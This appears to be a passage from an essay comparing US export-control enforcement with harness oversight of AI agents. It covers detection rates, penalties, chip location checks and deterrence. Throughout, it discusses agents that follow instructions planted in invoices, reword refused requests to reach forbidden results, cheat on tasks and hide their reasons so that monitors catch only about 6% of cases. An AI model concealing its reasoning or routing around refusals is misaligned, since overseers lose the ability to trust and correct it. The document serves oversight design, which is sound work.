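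This directs scrutiny to places where p, the share of improper requests in the earlier formula, is likely to be high. Nobody knows p for chip sales, but it isn't negligible. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central estimate. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. Under the rule, honest buyers in the five countries must now wait for a licence because of what others did.

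The rule's section on remote use closes a different gap. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. A data centre in a third country could therefore rent its chips to a Chinese company without breaking a truthful promise to keep them.

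According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the new licence requirement for remote use covers customers from Macau and from the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo. It applies once a data centre supplies them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed defined in the export rules. About 760 H200 chips would reach that limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one customer's work among several connected sites. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

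Exporters and data centres also have to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. American export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so an exporter can't rely on a customer's signed statement while ignoring signs that it is false. But the customer may be the exporter's only source of information about the intended use, and a convincing front company could deceive an exporter who made every reasonable enquiry.

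A company could require a review whenever an agent sends customer data to an outside address, whatever reason the agent gives. It could also treat giving an outsider access to data as releasing it, because a finance agent that kept the ledger on the company's own system could still reveal its contents by answering an outsider's questions.

### Warning signs that carry over to agents

Several of the signs that worried export officials and auditors have counterparts that a harness can check without asking the agent.

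| Warning sign in exports | Counterpart for an agent | What the harness can check |
|---|---|---|
| The order doesn't suit the buyer's known work | The capability goes well beyond the task | Whether the dates and fields in the call match the user's request |
| Orders outgrow the buyer's capacity to use them | The agent asks for far more records than the task needs | How many records earlier runs of the same task used |
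| The buyer is new and has left little trace | The data would go to an unfamiliar address or account | When somebody registered the address, and whether the company has used it before |
| The owners have links to a blacklisted firm | The request originates in outside material | Whether the recipient's name first appeared in a user's message or in a supplier's invoice |
| The goods pass through an intermediary | A sub-agent makes the request on another agent's orders | Whether the chain of orders leads back to a user |
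| Somebody who wants the sale presses to lift a hold | The agent rewords a request after a refusal | Whether the new call would have the same effect as the refused one |

A second request after a refusal is normal, because Codex and Claude Code both instruct agents to look for a safer route. It becomes suspicious if it would achieve the forbidden result by other means.

Other signs of a false purpose are absent or less reliable when the applicant is an AI agent. A clumsy forgery can expose a trafficker, but a planted instruction doesn't make a model's prose any clumsier. An agent also has no premises that an inspector could visit and find empty. Its past record is weaker evidence than a buyer's, because an agent that has behaved well for months can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a single invoice.

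Signs of this kind can change a reviewer's estimate of the risk much more than an acceptable reason does. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is improper, and that a sign appears in half of improper requests and 5% of proper ones. One sign raises the risk that a request is improper to about 1 in 100, two unrelated signs raise it to about 1 in 11, and three raise it to about 1 in 2. A single sign should therefore prompt a question, and several should stop the call. This calculation only works if the signs are unrelated. An honest annual audit would involve both an unusually broad request and an unusually large number of records, so for that task the two signs together would be little more evidence than one.

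An agent's declared purpose is cheaper to check than a buyer's. Somebody had to travel to the edge of Beijing to find out that New Matrix's office was empty, and no government could afford to do that for every order. A harness can look up an address or trace a recipient's name in well under a second, so it can run the same checks on every request that reaches the gate.

The checks would flag the finance agent's export of the whole ledger, because the accountant asked about one month. They would also flag an email to an address that appeared only in an invoice. They would not flag anything if the agent asked only for November's records, used them for the reconciliation, and a week later came across a planted instruction to send them elsewhere.

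## Whether later checks and penalties keep declarations honest

Only a later check could catch an agent that used November's records as promised and then sent them to an attacker a week afterwards. Later checks might also discourage false declarations, if the people or agents making them expect to lose more by cheating than they gain. Export officials have long relied on both effects, and recent audits of their work give some idea of how strong each is.

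### Coverage and power

A later check exposes misuse only if somebody carries it out and it works. Coverage, c, is the share of grants that somebody checks afterwards. Power, p, is the chance that a check exposes misuse when there is misuse to find. The chance of detecting any one misuse is then

d = c × p

If an auditor reviews one ledger export in ten and recognises misuse half the time, d is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Reviewing every export would raise d to 50%, and only a better check could raise it further.

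The formula assumes the auditor picks exports at random. An auditor who picks suspicious ones will check a larger share of the misused exports than of the honest ones, so c should then be the share of misused exports that are checked. Outsiders can rarely calculate that share because they don't know how many exports are misused.

### How many exports get a visit

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, American officials completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Only 54 took place before the bureau decided on a licence, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it visited a buyer in advance roughly once for every 565 applications.

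Coverage after shipment is also low. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares verifications with exports to China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications approved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
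| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 1 in 14,600 |

Suppose a buyer received 1,000 shipments, and officials checked shipments at random at the 2024 rate of 0.0097%. The chance of at least one visit would be 1 − (1 − 0.000097)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9%. If a visit exposed diversion half the time, a buyer who diverted all 1,000 shipments would have about a 5% chance of being caught this way.

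The true coverage was slightly lower, because officials approved the 642 checks but didn't complete them all. The auditors found 99 still open in the bureau's case system, some after several years. Nobody had carried out 23 of those 99 checks. The bureau's managers learned this from the auditors. Their system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to open the records one by one to find overdue checks.

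The bureau objects to comparisons with total exports. Responding to a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, it told the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. This is a fair point, since only 0.5% of American exports to China by value required a licence from the bureau in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The Export Compliance Training Institute's *An Update on the Changing Environment for Exports to China* puts the share that could go without a licence at 98.6% in 2022.

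Counting only the remaining 1.4% gives a more generous estimate. If the same share applied to the number of shipments in 2024, and every verification that year had gone to a shipment in that 1.4%, about 1 in 140 of them would have been checked. The real figure for sensitive goods must be lower, because the bureau also checks goods that needed no licence.

Staff numbers limit how far coverage could rise. Kurland told the Senate that the bureau had 11 export control officers abroad, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024).

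### What an unfavourable rating means

The auditors also looked at 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 544 of them favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). The bureau argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% of them had a result other than favourable.

The percentage does suggest that officials choose suspicious shipments, but it can't be applied to exports in general, and it doesn't show how many diversions the officials missed. Officials also chose inconsistently. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed gave no sign of using the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. They worked through millions of records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding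 a needle in a haystack".

The State Department, which runs its own checks on exported weapons, reports a higher unfavourable rate. In fiscal 2025 it closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the foreign party or considered it unreliable, and in 20 they couldn't confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods.

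Refusals to cooperate therefore contributed to more than half of the State Department's unfavourable results. The Commerce Department would normally rate such cases unverified, so the 27% is more comparable to Commerce's 20% than to its 6%. Neither figure is a rate of diversion, because a buyer might turn inspectors away either because it has sold the goods or because its government has told it to.

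### When nobody acts on the result

A check can expose a broken promise and still lead to no penalty. In the China and Hong Kong audit, 76 of the 99 open verifications were overdue for closure, half of them by more than a year. Because of the delays, officials had not opened investigative leads in five cases, and in 13 they had not put the buyers on the internal watch list that triggers closer screening of later applications.

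The auditors found similar gaps in the Russia-related cases:

- Officials had opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks.
- They had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list, and had added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition came 706 days after the check closed.
- A company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not answer the inspectors and had no premises there. The inspecting officer recommended it for the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

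The bureau accepted most of the auditors' recommendations. It rejected their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work.

The State Department has had the same difficulty with weapons. In *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), GAO reports that the Defense Department tracked more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken their promises about American arms. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It couldn't produce records showing whether it had decided that the rest met the legal test for reporting.

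Penalties also come slowly. The bureau opened 290 cases involving Russia or Belarus during the two years the auditors studied, and had closed seven of them. An investigation generally takes four or five years. A company whose harness records every contradiction could be just as slow to act if no one is responsible for reading the log. To avoid this, the harness could suspend the relevant permission as soon as it records a contradiction, and a person could decide whether to restore it.

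### An agent under constant inspection

A harness can check every call, which brings coverage close to 100%. The main problem is then the checks' power to detect cheating. When Bobadilla and colleagues compared the declared types of actions with the actions' effects, the comparison exposed only 3 of the 49 runs in which a model cheated, or about 6%. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%.

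Checking every run still detects only 6% of cheating runs if each check has a 6% chance of catching cheating. A random shipment to China in 2024 had a 0.01% chance of a visit, so even an export inspector who never missed anything would detect a far smaller share of diversions. The comparison is rough, because cheating runs and diverted shipments are different things and officials don't pick shipments at random. But it suggests that a company should put additional work into better checks, while an export agency would gain more from extra inspectors.

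An auditor who read the models' stated reasons could have had up to 90% power, but only because the models were candid, and a penalty could stop them from being candid.

Comparing a command's declared type with its effects is a weak check, partly because much of an agent's work changes nothing. The models in the experiment issued 3,714 shell commands and declared 96% of them read-only. Reading a file leaves it unchanged whatever the agent wants the information for, so the check cannot detect an agent that reads data for a bad purpose.

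An effect record also can't show how an agent uses information after reading it. Suppose the finance agent opens the ledger to match November's invoices and later helps the sales team plan its calls. It might put customers who pay late at the bottom of the call list. The harness would log that the agent read the ledger and wrote the list, and both actions would look routine. To catch this, an auditor would have to notice that the order of the names matched the payment histories. Once a salesperson had read the list, any further use of the information would happen outside the harness.

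Some checks can recover part of this lost power. Companies that rent out mailing lists plant false names in them, so that a letter to one of those names reveals unauthorised use. A company could similarly add an invented customer to its ledger, whose email address appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would show that somebody had used the ledger to send it. This would catch a sales mailing, but not a ranking that drew on the payment histories.

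Checking every call also produces more false alarms. In the EPISTEME experiment, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest calls would have produced about 70 false alarms, more than the number of runs that involved cheating. An auditor who gets mostly false alarms may stop investigating alarms, which would make the whole process less likely to catch cheating even though the software still checks every call.

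### Tracking chips from a distance

Regulators may be able to check exported AI chips as thoroughly as a harness can check an agent. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track where their chips are, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares ways of doing this and recommends a system based on pings, backed by physical inspections.

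A server at a known location sends the chip a short message, called a ping, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a congested network would also cause one. Inspectors would therefore treat a missing or late reply as a lead to investigate.

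CSET recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

Pings would help most against the kind of deception prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, since a dummy server can't reply. They would do little about a buyer who keeps the chips where it promised but uses them for a purpose it didn't declare. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the research institute IAPS, treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that defends location checks, addresses privacy concerns by saying that the software wouldn't reveal which models a chip was training.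 For the same reason, a ping can't show whether a declared purpose was true.

A log of an agent's calls is more informative than a ping because it includes the content of each call. But with either one, it is easier to confirm where something went than what somebody did with it.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the simplest economic model of crime, a penalty deters a rational cheat if

d × F > G

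Here d is the chance of detection, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If officials often fail to act on what they find, d has to be multiplied by the chance that they do act.

Suppose a buyer would gain $1 million by diverting one shipment. If d is the 2024 coverage rate for China and Hong Kong multiplied by a power of 50%, then d is about 1 in 20,500, and the penalty would have to exceed $20.5 billion to deter the buyer. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chip-making equipment to a blacklisted company. It was the bureau's second-largest penalty of that kind. At the same odds, a $252 million penalty would deter only buyers who stood to gain less than about $12,000.

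Random inspection alone therefore can't deter significant diversion. The actual deterrent is stronger, because officials choose what to inspect and also learn of diversion from sources such as informers, seizures and company disclosures. If this shipment were 100 times as likely as a random one to get a visit, a penalty of $205 million would be enough to deter diversion.

The bureau reports that its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, with prison sentences totalling 2,668 months. Those totals overstate the risk of being punished for lying about end use, because they include 192 months for a defendant convicted of cocaine and money-laundering conspiracies in a case about exported aircraft.

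The condition applies to an agent if its developer trains it with rewards and penalties. Suppose a shortcut earns the finance agent an extra reward of 1, and the penalty if it is caught is 2. If an auditor reads the agent's stated reasons and the agent is as candid as the models in the EPISTEME experiment, d is about 0.9. The expected penalty is then 1.8, which is enough to deter the shortcut. Once training has taught the agent to leave out its admissions, the auditor can judge only by the effects, and d falls to about 0.06. The expected penalty is then 0.12, which is less than the extra reward, and only a penalty above about 16 would deter the shortcut.

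A developer could encourage honest declarations by penalising admission less than concealment. American export enforcement does this for companies. Axelrod (2023), then the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, explains in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that a company that reports its own significant violation gets a reduced penalty. Since April 2023, deciding not to report one has counted against the company if officials later uncover the violation.

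The reduced penalty for misuse that the agent admits, R, has to be greater than the gain from misuse, G, so that misuse isn't worthwhile even with an admission. R also has to be less than the expected penalty for hiding misuse, which is the detection rate d times the full penalty F, so that the agent does better by admitting it. With a gain of 1, a detection rate of 6% and a full penalty of 20, R has to fall between 1 and 1.2, which leaves very little room for error. Raising d to 50% would widen the range to between 1 and 10, so better checks make it much easier to reward honesty without rewarding misuse.

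### Whether listing buyers opened doors in China

In October 2022, the United States began to penalise buyers whose governments kept inspectors out. A foreign government has 60 days to allow a check after the United States requests one. If it doesn't, the bureau may put the buyer on the Unverified List and, after another 60 days without a check, on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes the restrictions a buyer faces at the first step, when it is placed on that list. Its suppliers need a signed statement from the buyer for goods that require no licence, and they can no longer use the exceptions that let some controlled goods be exported without a licence. A buyer on the Entity List generally needs a licence for the goods it wants, and officials may refuse nearly every application.

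Approved verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. Axelrod credited the policy, which began six days into fiscal 2023. The Chinese government had not allowed a check for more than two years, but that fiscal year the bureau completed more than 130 in China, a record.

The two sets of numbers differ because the auditors counted approved verifications and included Hong Kong, while Axelrod counted completed checks in China. That is why the auditors reported 62 for a year when mainland China allowed none. The rise from none to more than 130 is therefore a better test of the policy than the rise from 62 to 238.

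The timing supports Axelrod. Within weeks of the change, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post (*Tech war*) that Chinese companies were contacting American officials to arrange checks, and that the bureau's staff at the Beijing embassy had suddenly become busy. By 15 December, successful checks had allowed the United States to remove 25 Chinese parties from its lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022).

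Other causes could have contributed:

- **The end of Covid restrictions.** Chinese officials had cited Covid controls when they refused or postponed earlier visits. But China didn't lift most of those controls until December 2022, after companies had begun asking for checks. Reopening can't explain the first visits, though it probably made later ones easier.
- **More checks everywhere.** Shepardson reported a worldwide total of about 1,151 checks before the increase, and Axelrod gave more than 1,500 for the following year. If approvals for China and Hong Kong had grown at that rate, they would have reached only about 81.
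- **The war in Ukraine.** Checks related to Russia and Belarus rose from 174 to 502 over the same two fiscal years. Many of them looked for goods passing through third countries, and some may have been in Hong Kong.
- **A backlog.** The record year included visits that officials had been waiting more than two years to make. Approvals fell to 174 in fiscal 2024, although that was still almost three times the figure for 2022.

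The same policy failed in Russia. The United States moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List in December 2022 after their government continued to prevent checks, and Kurland reported in January 2024 that every Russian company on the Unverified List had been moved too. Russian buyers had little left to lose because the United States was already refusing Russia most sensitive goods, whereas Chinese companies still depended on American suppliers. The deterrence condition predicts this result, because F is close to zero when a penalty takes away little of value.

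The policy probably caused most of the early rise in checks in mainland China, but it can't account for the whole increase from 62 to 238. The improvement also may not last. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, welcomed China's better cooperation but said it was "not the first time we've seen such a change of attitude", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

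The policy also raised coverage without giving inspectors more power. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* summarises a congressional complaint that checks in China require the Chinese government's approval and must happen within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, American officers can often visit up to five years after shipment. A buyer in China that wanted to divert a machine could wait until the deadline had passed.

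A company could set a similar rule for the outside services its agents use. If a service that received customer data failed to supply its access logs within a fixed time, the harness would stop sending it customer data. The rule would work only on services whose operators wanted to keep the company's business.

### Who pays for a false declaration

The largest export-control fines have gone to sellers. Besides Applied Materials, the bureau fined Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei, and Cadence Design Systems $95 million in 2025 for supplying chip-design tools to blacklisted buyers in China. The sellers could have refused the sales, and they were subject to American law, which made them easier to fine than the foreign buyers.

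When an agent requests a capability, the operator is in the seller's position because it decides whether to grant the request. The developer that trained the model could also bear responsibility, or the operator could penalise the agent by reducing its permissions.

| Who bears the penalty | What they could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | How broad the tools are, what the agent may read and how often auditors check | It can't retrain a model that hides its reasons |
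| The developer | How truthfully the model declares its purpose | It doesn't control the operator's tools or data |
| The agent | What the agent can do next | The loss may have no effect on how the model behaves |

Withdrawing the finance agent's export tool would protect the ledger whatever had caused the false declaration, but it wouldn't necessarily deter the agent. A model that doesn't learn between sessions can't remember losing the tool, and a fresh copy with the same permissions would behave as the first one did. Telling the agent about the penalty in its instructions might influence it, and penalties during training could change it permanently, though both carry the same risk of making it less candid. Withdrawing the tool would mainly inconvenience the accountant, who would have to look up the invoices some other way.

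A fair penalty would depend on what caused the false declaration. If the agent was following an instruction planted in an invoice, the operator could have limited the damage with narrower tools, and the developer could have made the model better at resisting such instructions. If the agent concealed a shortcut that nobody had suggested, its training is more likely to be at fault. Investigators could replay the task without the planted instruction, and if the agent still declared a false purpose, the developer would bear more of the responsibility.

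There is a good case for holding the operator responsible first, because it benefits from the work and sets the coverage of later checks. A penalty on the operator therefore gives it a reason to raise d, which a penalty on the agent does not. If replays suggested the model was at fault, the operator could recover some of the cost from the developer under a contract. This would be harsh on a small company that had bought an agent in good faith and could not run replays, so the developer might have to supply the logs and test results needed for an investigation.

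### Measuring deterrence directly

Export agencies could learn much more from their inspections by choosing some of them at random. If officials visited the recipients of 300 random shipments of sensitive goods and found no violations, they could be about 95% confident that such visits would find violations in fewer than 1% of shipments. A second team could return unannounced to some buyers with favourable ratings to estimate how much the visits miss. Publishing the number of checks requested and completed each month, with Hong Kong listed separately from mainland China, would also give a clearer answer about the Unverified List.

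With agents, researchers can create misuse and so measure power exactly. They could give an auditor a set of runs that included known cases of cheating, some with frank reasons and some with misleading ones, and count how many the auditor caught. They could then train four copies of one model on tasks with a tempting shortcut worth an extra reward of 1, and penalise each detected use of the shortcut by 5:

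| Copy | Coverage | Power | Chance of detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 9% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 4.05 |

If the deterrence condition describes how models learn, only the fourth copy should stop taking the shortcut, and the second and third should behave alike. If those two behave differently, frequent weak checks and rare strong ones affect a model differently, and a company would need to know which to use.

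The researchers would need a separate count of every use of the shortcut, and that count must not affect the penalties. Otherwise they couldn't tell a copy that had stopped cheating from one that had learned to cheat undetected. With about 200 test runs per copy, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 20% of runs to 10%. They would also compare each copy's declared purposes with what it did, because a copy that cheated less but lied more about the rest would be harder to audit than the original.
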